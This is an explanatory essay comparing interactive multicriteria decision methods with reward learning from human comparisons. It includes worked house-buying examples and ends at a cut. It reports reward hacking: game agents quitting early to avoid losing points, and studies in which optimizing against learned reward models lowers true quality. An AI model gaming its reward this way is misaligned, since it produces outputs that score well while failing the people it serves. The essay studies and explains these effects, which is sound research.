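# Lessons from interactive multicriteria decision methods for eliciting human preferences

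## Interactive decision methods and reward learning

Interactive multicriteria methods help a person choose when several criteria matter and no option is best on all of them. A computer proposes options, the person reacts, and the computer uses the reaction to propose better ones. Specialists in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and management, built the first such methods in the early 1970s. Reward learning is a newer technique from artificial intelligence. Developers ask people which of two outputs of an AI system is better, fit a model to the answers, and train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. Both techniques infer what people want from their answers to simple questions. Researchers who work on interactive methods have had decades to study how people answer such questions and what mistakes they make.

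### A choice between three homes

Suppose a buyer has to choose between three homes and cares about price, size and location, which are called the criteria. The buyer is the decision maker, the person whose decision the method supports and who will live with the result. The last column of the table converts each measurement to a score out of ten, where higher is better.

| Home | Price | Size | Walk to the station | Marks for price, size, location |
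|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | €240,000 | 60 m² | 5 minutes | 8, 3, 9 |
| Terraced house | €280,000 | 90 m² | 20 minutes | 6, 8, 5 |
| Cottage | €300,000 | 85 m² | 25 minutes | 5, 7, 4 |

The buyer can rule out the cottage at once because it costs more than the terraced house, has less space and is further from the station. The terraced house dominates the cottage, which means that the house is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An option is Pareto optimal when no available option dominates it, so any gain on one criterion requires a loss on another. The flat and the terraced house are both Pareto optimal. The flat is cheaper and closer to the station but the house is larger, so which is better depends on how much the buyer values space relative to price and distance, which the table doesn't show.

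To represent the buyer's judgment in a computer, researchers usually assume a value function, a rule that combines an option's scores on all criteria into one number, which is higher for options the person prefers. The simplest kind multiplies each score by a weight for that criterion and adds the results. With weights of 0.4 for price, 0.3 for size and 0.3 for location, the flat gets 6.8 and the terraced house 6.3. Changing the weights to 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25 reverses their order, with 6.25 for the flat and 6.55 for the house. No set of positive weights can put the cottage above the terraced house, although a buyer who cares a great deal about size might still rank the cottage above the flat.

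A weighted sum is a strong assumption, because value functions can also curve. Ten extra square metres, for instance, may matter a lot in a small flat and hardly at all in a large house. Using any value function also assumes that the person can compare every pair of options. The tutorial *MCDM, EMO and Hybrid Approaches* (2022), whose title abbreviates multi-criteria decision making and evolutionary multi-objective optimization, also allows for pairs that a person finds incomparable, which a single number per option cannot represent.

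Nobody can look up the buyer's weights, and the buyer probably could not state them. But a choice reveals something about them. If the buyer prefers the terraced house to the flat, and if a weighted sum is the right form, then the house must have the higher total:

6·w(price) + 8·w(size) + 5·w(location) > 8·w(price) + 3·w(size) + 9·w(location)

This simplifies to 5·w(size) > 2·w(price) + 4·w(location). The first set of weights above fails this test and the second passes. One answer has ruled out a region of possible weights, and we can already use the remaining weights to infer something about the buyer's preferences among homes they have never seen.

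### The interactive loop

A person can choose among three homes without a computer. The methods of the 1970s addressed problems in which nobody could list the options, because every plan that satisfied a set of constraints was one. Linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums, was by then popular in large Western companies and in Gosplan, the Soviet Union's central planning agency. It could handle only one goal, but managers often had several. According to *MCDM, EMO and Hybrid Approaches*, the arrival of teletypes connected to mainframe computers suggested a way to handle them, in which the manager guides the search and the computer does the calculations.

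An interactive method alternates between questioning the decision maker and computing new options to show. In outline it goes like this:

1. The computer finds one or a few options, normally Pareto optimal ones, from arbitrary starting weights or from targets that the decision maker names.
2. The decision maker looks at these options and their scores.
3. The decision maker answers a query, which is one question put to a person. It may ask which of two options is better, or which criterion could get worse so that another can improve.
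4. The computer uses the answer to narrow down the weights, or the part of the range of options in which it searches.
5. It computes new options, and the loop repeats until the decision maker accepts one.

The methods differ mainly in the answer required at step 3, which is only a yes or no in some methods and an exact rate of exchange between criteria in others.

The same buyer might be searching in a town with 4,000 homes for sale, 600 of them Pareto optimal. Using equal weights, the program first proposes a house of 75 square metres, a 12-minute walk from the station. The buyer finds it cramped and says that a longer walk would be acceptable. The program puts more weight on size and proposes a house of 95 square metres, 22 minutes away. Considering that specific walk, the buyer decides it is too long after all. The third proposal is between the first two in size and distance, and the buyer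 accepts it. The program has found a suitable home without learning the buyer's full value function.

In one variant, the program prompts the buyer for guidance while it is still searching, before it has reached any Pareto optimal option. This saves computation when each full search requires a lot of it, and the program can adjust if the buyer's wishes change during the search.

The field had two alternatives to this questioning. One was to settle the decision maker's preferences first and then optimize once. Goal programming, which dates from the late 1950s, worked this way. The decision maker set a target for each criterion, and an algorithm found the plan with the smallest weighted deviations from those targets. The original procedure had no step for revising the targets. This approach requires people to state their preferences before they know what is available, and often before they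 have worked out what they want. Small errors at this stage can lead to an entirely different solution. In the table of homes, moving ten of the hundred points of weight to size, five from price and five from location, changed the winner.

The other alternative was to compute every Pareto optimal option, or a dense sample of them, and let the decision maker pick. With two or three criteria, the computer can draw the options as a curve or a surface. With more criteria, the options can't be drawn this way, a fair sample needs a very large number of points, and the choice is as hard as before. Pairwise comparisons are of little help. A buyer who goes through 600 homes, keeping only the winner each time, still has to make 599 comparisons.

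Interactive methods avoid both problems by asking only about options close to something the person might choose, and by letting people learn from what they see. This is a good argument about what people can know and when. But the methods depend more on each answer, because a careless reply in the second round affects which options the decision maker sees in the third.

### From comparisons to a reward model

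In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out behavior, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to receive more. Somebody has to write the rule that determines the reward. In a game, the score may be enough, but nobody knows how to write the rule for a helpful answer or a considerate household robot, and the system can exploit a rule that is slightly wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. It traces the remedy to two research groups that independently proposed in 2011 that the system should infer its objective from human judgments such as "this attempt was better than that one".

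The best-known application is to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. This makes them better at continuing documents than at answering people, so developers first train them further on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, a person usually paid to judge such outputs, picks the better one. Developers use these judgments for further training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer says that the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing", while the other says that people built a special rocket and came home safely. Most raters would presumably pick the second. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this procedure standard,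 used roughly 100,000 comparisons.

Raters compare answers instead of writing an ideal one because judging is easier than writing. Lambert adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that the chosen answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the other one. Some rating screens also record how much better it is. In early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raters used an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they preferred.

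The developers then fit a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score the outputs of an AI system. It is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number, r. What connects these numbers to the raters' choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

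If the reward model gives the rocket story 2.5 and the Apollo answer 1.5, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts a rater will choose the rocket story 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The other 27% in the first case might come from raters who chose the Apollo answer by mistake or from raters who preferred it, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

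In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so the computer looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the rocket story, the penalty is 0.31. If the model had scored the two answers the other way round, the penalty would be 1.31, and the computer would move the scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 2.5 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

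In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model tends to drift towards answers that score well because of some flaw in the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula but skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

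### The hidden rule in both procedures

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), which shares its title with Lambert's textbook, describes the reward as a latent utility, which nobody observes and the statistician infers from comparisons. This is the same thing as a value function. The simplest reward model also computes it as a weighted sum. The computer represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The buyer's sum had three terms that a person had named, whereas LLaMA 7B, a small language model by today's standards, has 4,096 features whose meanings no one chose.

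When a rater picks the rocket story, the effect on the weights is much the same as when the buyer picks the terraced house. However, the inequality for the homes excluded every set of weights inconsistent with the buyer's choice. The Bradley–Terry model makes such weights less likely without ruling them out, so one mistaken choice does less damage.

The two procedures also require different amounts of information about preferences. An interactive method can stop as soon as the decision maker is satisfied, even if the value function is still poorly known away from the chosen solution. A reward model has to score answers no rater has seen, on any subject users might raise, while training pushes toward whatever answers score highest. It also learns from people who usually judge on someone else's behalf.

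In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, Lambert doubts that it is reasonable to assume a hidden rule exists. The standard justification for this assumption is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that a person's preferences fit a single utility function if they satisfy a few conditions, one of which is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions holds for raters, whose preferences drift, depend on how a question is framed, and are sometimes circular. Much of this applies to home buyers too. The buyer in the example changed their mind after a walk in the rain, and the program adjusted. A reward model trained on last month's comparisons cannot adjust unless its developers collect new ones.

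### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons determined the whole reward in the InstructGPT recipe, but they now share that role with automated checks and AI feedback. For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use rewards that a computer can check without a rater or reward model, by matching the final answer against a known solution or running tests on the code. For much of the remaining work, another AI system compares the responses. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs between one dollar and more than ten, while one by an AI system costs less than a cent, and describes AI feedback as having become the default.

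*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, goes further and describes a training process without any conventional reward model. Rules and test cases handle the tasks that are easy to check. For the others, the language model itself grades answers using rubrics, and the company needed only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric splits the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, which an AI judge scores one by one before a formula combines the scores into one reward. Researchers who work on multicriteria decision methods would recognize the table of homes in this procedure. They might also recognize the practice of choosing the criteria, and how to combine them, before seeing the options.

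Human comparisons are still used, though it is hard to say how much they matter. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, see a growing reliance on human feedback because many realistic language tasks have no dependable checker. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on human feedback but disclosing little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers a model that is no longer the company's newest, lists human-preference data among the training material but gives no amount. Lambert, speaking in March 2026, thought human preferences were still in use but were no longer the industry's main focus.

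These accounts conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek's report is first-hand but covers only one company, while the broader statements about dependence come from the introductions to research papers, which tend to repeat earlier papers. Lambert says the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders can see that the leading laboratories keep paying for human comparisons and guard them as a competitive advantage. A fairly small contract with a data supplier costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

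In a lecture, Lambert cites studies in which the best mixture sent most comparisons to AI systems and the hard ones to people. Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human answers are noisy but not very biased, while AI answers are biased but not very noisy. If developers divide the work this way, human raters will see fewer pairs, and those pairs will be the difficult ones.

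## When a finding about decision makers applies to raters

Suppose an experiment showed that home buyers give too much weight to whichever criterion comes first in the table. A developer who pays people to compare chatbot answers might expect raters to make a similar mistake. This expectation rests on up to four premises:

1. **Same task.** The rater performs the same mental task as the decision maker.
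2. **Same causes.** Raters make mistakes for the same reasons as decision makers.
3. **Same use.** The answers serve the same purpose in both settings.
4. **Same remedies.** Whatever corrects a decision maker's errors is also available for raters.

*Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) compares decision support with the branch of machine learning that includes reward learning. Most of the differences it lists are reasons to doubt one of these premises.

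### A table of numbers and two long texts

The buyer and the rater are often asked the same question, which of two options is better. Raters' choices also seem to depend on a manageable number of criteria. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues used a neural network to extract features from the answers in seven collections of comparisons. A small number of understandable features explained most of what the raters preferred. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten features, such as whether an answer had several paragraphs and used headers, explained much of it. A rater comparing two essays may therefore be doing roughly what the buyer does with three columns of numbers.

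But the researchers found those features afterwards, and nobody had listed them for the raters. The buyer starts with price, size and distance, and knows that cheaper is better. A rater has to read both texts, notice how they differ and decide which differences matter before weighing them. In decision support, somebody has already done this work. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe constructing criteria as a stage that comes before modeling preferences, and the criteria depend on the person. Parents with young children need different criteria for choosing a holiday than a couple without children, even if the available holidays are the same.

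An experiment with lawyers suggests that judging a text against a list of criteria is very different from judging it as a whole. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When practicing lawyers scored the documents against a list of criteria, the average rank correlation with the intended order was only 0.150, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they compared whole documents in pairs, the correlation was 0.908, and the work took less than half as long. The lawyers don't seem to have compared documents by adding up scores on the listed criteria.

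The gap was much smaller for individual judgments, with 0.669 for comparisons and 0.542 for scores. Yang and colleagues also caution that people who agree may only be responding to the same surface features, which can be loosely related to quality.

The criteria also vary with who is rating and what they have been told to do. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the annotators in two other collections disliked them. The instructions in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) put correctness first and allowed annotators to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only as tie-breakers. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), each annotator had to assess 450 pairs in raw text and ignore its many formatting marks. Annotators in both studies were applying someone else's criteria, whereas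 a buyer applies their own. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), however, chose the answer they would prefer to receive, which is close to what a buyer does. How closely rating resembles buying therefore depends partly on the instructions.

### Owning the decision and judging for pay

Buyers and raters have the same limits on attention and memory, and both get tired, so there is good reason to expect them to make at least some of the same errors. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023) similarly applied findings about survey respondents to raters in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, because they knew of no study that had measured how fatigue or distraction affects raters in reward learning.

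Decision makers and raters differ most in their motives. A careless buyer may end up living in the wrong house, while a rater paid per judgment earns more by answering quickly, and other people will use the resulting chatbot. Kaufmann and colleagues warn of satisficing, which means giving a quick, acceptable answer instead of thinking, and of its extreme form, picking the same response to every question.

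Operations researchers take this difference seriously in their own experiments. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, accept students as decision makers only if the problem makes them genuinely responsible for the final solution. Few rating jobs would meet this condition, though some come closer. In an early experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, for example, the researchers judged one of the tasks themselves.

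A rater can also misunderstand what the developer wants, which is hardly possible for a buyer pursuing their own goal. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their freelance raters on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summary task. Each item had four options, so guessing would have produced 25% agreement. But the researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of a small sample, so some of their disagreement with the raters must reflect differences in taste or the difficulty of the items.

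Owning the decision can cause errors too. In real applications, decision makers stop after surprisingly few rounds. Afsar and colleagues mention one explanation, which is that people react more strongly to losses than to gains. Moving from one Pareto optimal option to another always means giving something up, which is stressful. A rater who prefers the shorter of two answers gives up nothing, so this error may be rare among raters.

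### Recommending an option and training on a score

In both settings, someone estimates a value function from a person's answers in order to find options the person would like. Kaufmann and colleagues describe learning a reward model as a special case of preference elicitation, which means systematically finding out what someone prefers. But the settings also differ, so a method that produces a more accurate value function may not be equally useful in both.

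Unlike a rater, a decision maker sees the option recommended from their answers and can refuse it. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) describes how decision makers check what their answers lead to and develop their preferences as they go. For example, if the program overestimates how much a house buyer cares about size, it will propose a large house in the wrong place, and the buyer will say no.

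In reward learning, nobody inspects each output before the system learns from it. Training reinforces high-scoring answers, and searching harder for them finds both more good answers and more that score well only because the reward model overrates them.

Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average is then expected to be only two points better than average, so selecting for high scores still helps. True quality falls only if something else goes wrong. For example, the reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the search may then find answers longer than any the raters saw.

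Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. Finally, they optimized against the smaller models and tracked the true score.

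The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in true score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's answers have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

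More comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. In this experiment, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues point out that they measured only the gap between the reward model and the labels, so any gap between the labels and what people want is additional.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same problem in methods such as direct preference optimization, which train no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality.

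In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of data. They treated a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well, and it also implies quickly diminishing returns. The safe amount of optimization also grows only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in data adds about the same amount.

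All three studies used AI systems as judges, but *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) used human labels to train a scorer for a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. One author watched 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better. Excluding pairs too close to call, the judgments matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. At each step, the robot's planning program tried out 256 sequences of movements and favored those with high scores. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the program favored high scores only slightly, but in none of 20 when it searched hard for the highest scores. The program started from a simple controller that imitated demonstrations, which opened the drawer in all 10 of its own runs.

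This is the most serious problem for the premise that the answers are used in the same way. The labels were almost perfect, but the scorer learned from them was still wrong about movements they did not cover. A technique that makes people's answers more accurate may therefore help less in reward learning than in decision support, where the decision maker can still reject a bad recommendation.

Developers can narrow the difference by collecting new judgments on what the system currently produces. Bakshi and Bose found that labeling the planner's own movements helped more than the other fixes they tried. Interactive methods have always done something similar, since each new question is about what the program has just proposed.

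### Going back to one person and pooling thousands

Some remedies work for both decision makers and raters. Developers can write clearer instructions, and in some projects raters can ask questions by chat while they work. Developers can also ask someone the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

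But decision support usually involves much more contact with the person. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes an analyst, a specialist who leads the process, builds the model with the decision maker and tries to reduce the influence of arbitrary judgments. If the decision maker is unhappy with a recommendation, they can review the answers together or change the problem itself. If a buyer prefers the first home to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, the analyst can present all three together and ask about the contradiction, and the buyer may learn something from it.

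In a large pool of raters, those three answers may come from three people, none of whom has contradicted themselves, so going back to any of them would not resolve anything. Datasets are also large and have many contributors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 judgments from workers on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, in sessions of 15 or 20 items. Training also doesn't normally pause for people to respond. In their survey of the field, Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as a practical advantage that nobody has to be continuously present.

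When developers pool answers from many raters, errors that differ from person to person can partly cancel out. Developers can also discard answers, while an analyst cannot discard the only decision maker. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks and similar problems. Developers can also hire another rater when one gets tired.

### Which premises each kind of finding needs

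A finding about single judgments, such as a tendency to overweight one criterion, applies to raters only if they do the same task and the same causes are present. How their answers are used later doesn't affect whether they make the error, but it does affect how much harm the error does. If the finding includes a remedy, that remedy must also be available for raters.

Findings about sequences, such as how answers change over an hour of questions, also apply to raters only if the task and the causes are the same, and the sequences must be similar as well. A home buyer's tenth question is about homes much like those in the ninth, while a rater may go from a question about the moon landing to one about a tax form. A judgment that the change is good or bad carries over only if the answers are also used in the same way. A buyer whose answers shift may be learning, and the program can follow the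 latest answers, but standard reward model training gives early and late answers equal weight.

Whether a finding about an algorithm applies to raters depends most on whether the answers are put to the same use. For example, a rule that finds one good home in few questions may be poor at producing scores that stay reliable when an optimizer searches hard for high ones. These findings often involve no human psychology. Afsar and colleagues found that most experiments on interactive methods had no real decision maker, and much research on reward learning also relies on simulated answers. Such results apply to raters only if raters make errors like those in the simulation. A rule that returns contradictory answers to the person who gave them also needs the same remedies to be available, because that person must be able to reconsider.

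## The main interactive methods and the questions they ask

A decision maker can answer a computer's questions by stating weights directly, giving an exact rate of exchange between two criteria, setting a desired level for each criterion, choosing the better of two options, or accepting or rejecting a proposed change. Some of these answers are easy to give but provide little information, so the computer needs more of them than it would of harder, more informative answers. The main families of interactive methods balance ease against information differently.

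### Asking for exchange rates

Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg (1972), in *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization*, illustrated their method on the running of an academic department. Suppose the head of such a department has to divide staff time between teaching and research, and already has a provisional plan. One round would go like this:

1. The computer asks how many extra hours of research would exactly make up for losing one course. The head says 50.
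2. The computer gives each course a weight of 50 and each hour of research a weight of 1, and finds the feasible plan with the highest weighted total.
3. It lists several plans that lie between the provisional plan and the new one, and the head picks the best of them.
4. That plan becomes the provisional one, and the next round starts with a new exchange rate.

The weight of criterion i is w(i) = Δf(j)/Δf(i), where Δf(j) is the change in a reference criterion j, here research hours, that exactly compensates for a change Δf(i) in criterion i. The computer has to repeat the question in every round because the rate holds only near the current plan. A department with forty courses might give up one for 20 hours of research, while a department with ten might want 200 hours.

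The method assumes that the head has a value function that is smooth and concave, which roughly means that further gains matter less the more one already has. The computer doesn't have this function, so in step 2 it assumes a constant slope and may go too far, which the head corrects in step 3. *MCDM, EMO and Hybrid Approaches* explains that this is a climbing algorithm from 1956 in which a person supplies the direction and length of each step. The mathematics is sound if the head's answers are exact, but few people could say whether the right number is 50 or 70.

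### Proposing a trade

In *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, Zionts and Wallenius (1976) ask much less of the decision maker, who only has to answer yes or no to particular trades. But the basic version of their method assumes that the value function is a weighted sum.

Suppose a buyer has found six homes at the same price and cares only about size and location, each scored from 0 to 10.

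| Home | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 9 |
| F | 0 | 10 |

All six are Pareto optimal. Zionts and Wallenius designed their method for linear programs, in which any mixture of two plans is also a plan. A weighted sum then always has a maximum at a corner of the set of plans, so the computer needs to visit only corners. Here A, B, D, E and F are the corners, and each has the next corner up or down the list as its neighbor. If w is the weight on size and 1 − w the weight on location, the search goes as follows:

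1. The computer starts with equal weights. D has the highest total, 7.
2. It proposes the two trades that lead from D to its neighbors. The buyer would give up three marks for location to gain two for size, which means moving to B. The buyer would not give up three marks for size to gain two for location, which would mean moving to E.
3. Each answer becomes a constraint on the weights. Preferring B to D means that 9w + 4(1 − w) > 7, so w must be above 0.6. Preferring D to E means only that w is above 0.4, which adds nothing.
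4. The computer looks for the weights that satisfy all the constraints by the widest margin. Both margins grow with w, so it chooses the highest value it allows, say 0.99. Now A wins, with 9.9.
5. The computer proposes moving from A to B, which costs one mark for size and gains four for location. The buyer accepts, so w must be below 0.8.
6. The widest margin is now at w = 0.7, where B wins with 7.5. The buyer has already preferred B to both of its neighbors, and the search stops.

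The buyer has answered three simple questions without having to name a number. The computer overshot to A in step 4 because a yes shows only that size matters more than the computer had estimated, not how much more.

The search could never have reached C. A mixture halfway between B and D would score 8 for size and 5.5 for location, which is better than C, so either B or D always has a higher weighted total than C. This does no harm in a linear program, because the mixture is itself available. But the buyer can't buy half of each house, and may well like C best.

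Zionts and Wallenius later extended the approach to curved value functions in *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method*. The computer still translates the answers into constraints on weights, but the weights now only approximate the person's value function. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming* points out that these constraints can contradict one another, so the computer has to drop some of them. This can happen even when a person answers every question faithfully, because the computer is approximating a curve with straight lines.

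### Naming a desired level

A home buyer usually gives an estate agent goals, such as "at least 90 square metres, and no more than ten minutes from the station", rather than weights or trade-offs. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions*, saw strong evidence that decision makers tend to think in such goals rather than in utilities, and built the reference point method on it.

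The decision maker names a desired level g(i) for each criterion, and the computer finds the option that minimizes

max over i of (g(i) − f(i))/w(i) + ρ · Σ (g(i) − f(i))/w(i)

Here f(i) is the option's actual level, and the w(i) are positive factors that put the criteria on a common scale. The first term is the option's worst shortfall. The second, with a very small ρ, breaks ties in favor of the option with the smaller total shortfall.

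Suppose the buyer of the six homes asks for 9 on size and 6 on location, which no home offers. B misses the location target by two marks and D misses the size target by two, but C misses each by only one, so the computer proposes C. If the buyer had asked for 6 and 3, the computer would still have proposed C, because only C exceeds both targets by two marks. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, showed that any desired point, attainable or not, can replace weights in this way. The buyer looks at C, revises the targets if necessary, and stops when satisfied.

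The method makes no assumption about the buyer's value function. Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, say that it doesn't necessarily seek the optimum of any utility function, only a series of options that the person may find interesting. This is an advantage in a house hunt but a handicap for training a reward model, because a list of targets and proposals gives no score to options outside the search.

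Pekka Korhonen and colleagues changed the method to show the person more than one proposal at a time. In the reference direction approach, the computer draws a line from the current option towards the desired levels, finds the Pareto optimal options along it, and lets the person browse through them. A later version, Pareto Race, works like driving a car, with keys for steering, accelerating and braking, while bars on the screen show how each criterion changes.

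Because this approach restricts people so little, it can also test the weighted sum. Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, had 72 management students use it to choose one of 33 washing machines by price, washing time and electricity consumption. Of the 22 Pareto optimal machines, 12 were like home C in that no weighted sum could put them first. The students chose one of these 12 in 42 of 72 cases. Random picks among the 22 would have produced about 39 such choices, so the weighted sum had no predictive value here.

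In the homes problem, by contrast, no weighted sum could select 6 of the 24 Pareto optimal homes, and only 4 of 71 students chose one of those six, where random picking would have produced about 18. The students found this problem more relevant, and some were looking for an apartment at the time. A weighted sum may therefore describe some choices well and others hardly at all, and the designer of a method cannot know in advance which kind a new problem will be. The computer also had some influence on the choices, since the students saw only the options along the paths it chose.

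### Comparing a few options and keeping every rule that fits

Ordinal regression infers a value function from comparisons of real options. The decision maker ranks a few options they know well, and the computer searches for a function that reproduces the ranking and can then score all the other options. In the original method, UTA, the function is a sum of curves, one per criterion, each made of a few straight segments that never slope downward.

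Suppose the buyer of the six homes prefers C to B and B to D. No weighted sum can reproduce these answers, because the first requires a weight on size below 0.5 and the second requires one above 0.6. UTA detects such a conflict by allowing each option's value an error and minimizing the total error. If the minimum is zero, some function fits the answers. If it isn't, *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) lists three possible responses: give the curves more pieces, ask the person to revise the ranking, or accept a function that only nearly fits.

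More pieces are enough here. Let each curve bend once, at a mark of 5. Then this function fits both answers:

- The first five marks for size add 0.5 in total, and the next five add 0.2.
- The first five marks for location add 0.3 in total, and the next five add nothing.

C gets 0.92, B gets 0.90 and D gets 0.88. The same function is consistent with all three answers the buyer gave during the search by trades, which ended at B. So a buyer with this value function would have answered every question truthfully and still missed the best home.

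Many other two-piece functions fit as well, and all of them put C first among the six homes. Let q be the value of the upper five marks for size, r that of the lower five for location, and t that of the upper five for location. C has one mark less than B for size and one more for location, so preferring C means that r > q. Preferring B to D means that two upper marks for size outweigh one lower and two upper marks for location:

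0.4q > 0.2r + 0.4t

Together these give t < q/2. Home F's only advantage over C is the upper location marks, worth t. C's advantage over F is three upper marks for size, worth 0.6q, plus the value of the lower five. Since 0.6q alone is more than t, C is the better home overall. Similar sums show that C also beats A and E, so the computer can rule out three homes after the buyer has compared only the other three.

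UTA bases its recommendations on just one of the functions that fit the person's answers. In *Robust Ordinal Regression*, Greco and Słowiński call the choice of function rather arbitrary, and their group's method uses all the fitting functions to produce two rankings. One option is necessarily at least as good as another if every fitting function scores it at least as high, and possibly at least as good if at least one does. Before the person compares any options, the necessary ranking contains only the cases where one option dominates another. Each new comparison adds to the necessary ranking and removes something from the possible one, and the person can object to any conclusion that looks wrong.

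The robust method also allows any curve that never goes down, not just those made of straight pieces. This is safer, but it weakens the conclusions. The buyer might value a perfect location far more than a very good one, in which case F would win, and the two answers don't rule this out. The necessary ranking now puts C above only B and D. If C is the best, the buyer needs three more comparisons to establish it, for a total of five. Finding the best of six homes without a model also takes five.

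The robust method saves more effort on longer lists because it can combine answers. The buyer's choice of B over D shows that going from 7 to 9 on size is worth more than going from 4 to 7 on location. Suppose the buyer also prefers a home with 10 for size and 7 for location to one with 9 for both. Then going from 9 to 10 on size is worth more than going from 7 to 9 on location. Together, these answers imply that the buyer would prefer a home with 10 for size and 4 for location to one with 7 for size and 9 for location, although the buyer has seen neither.

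A standard reward model is closer to the original UTA, because training produces only one of the many functions that would fit the comparisons about equally well. The model scores every answer, including those that the other functions would score differently.

### Which questions people can answer

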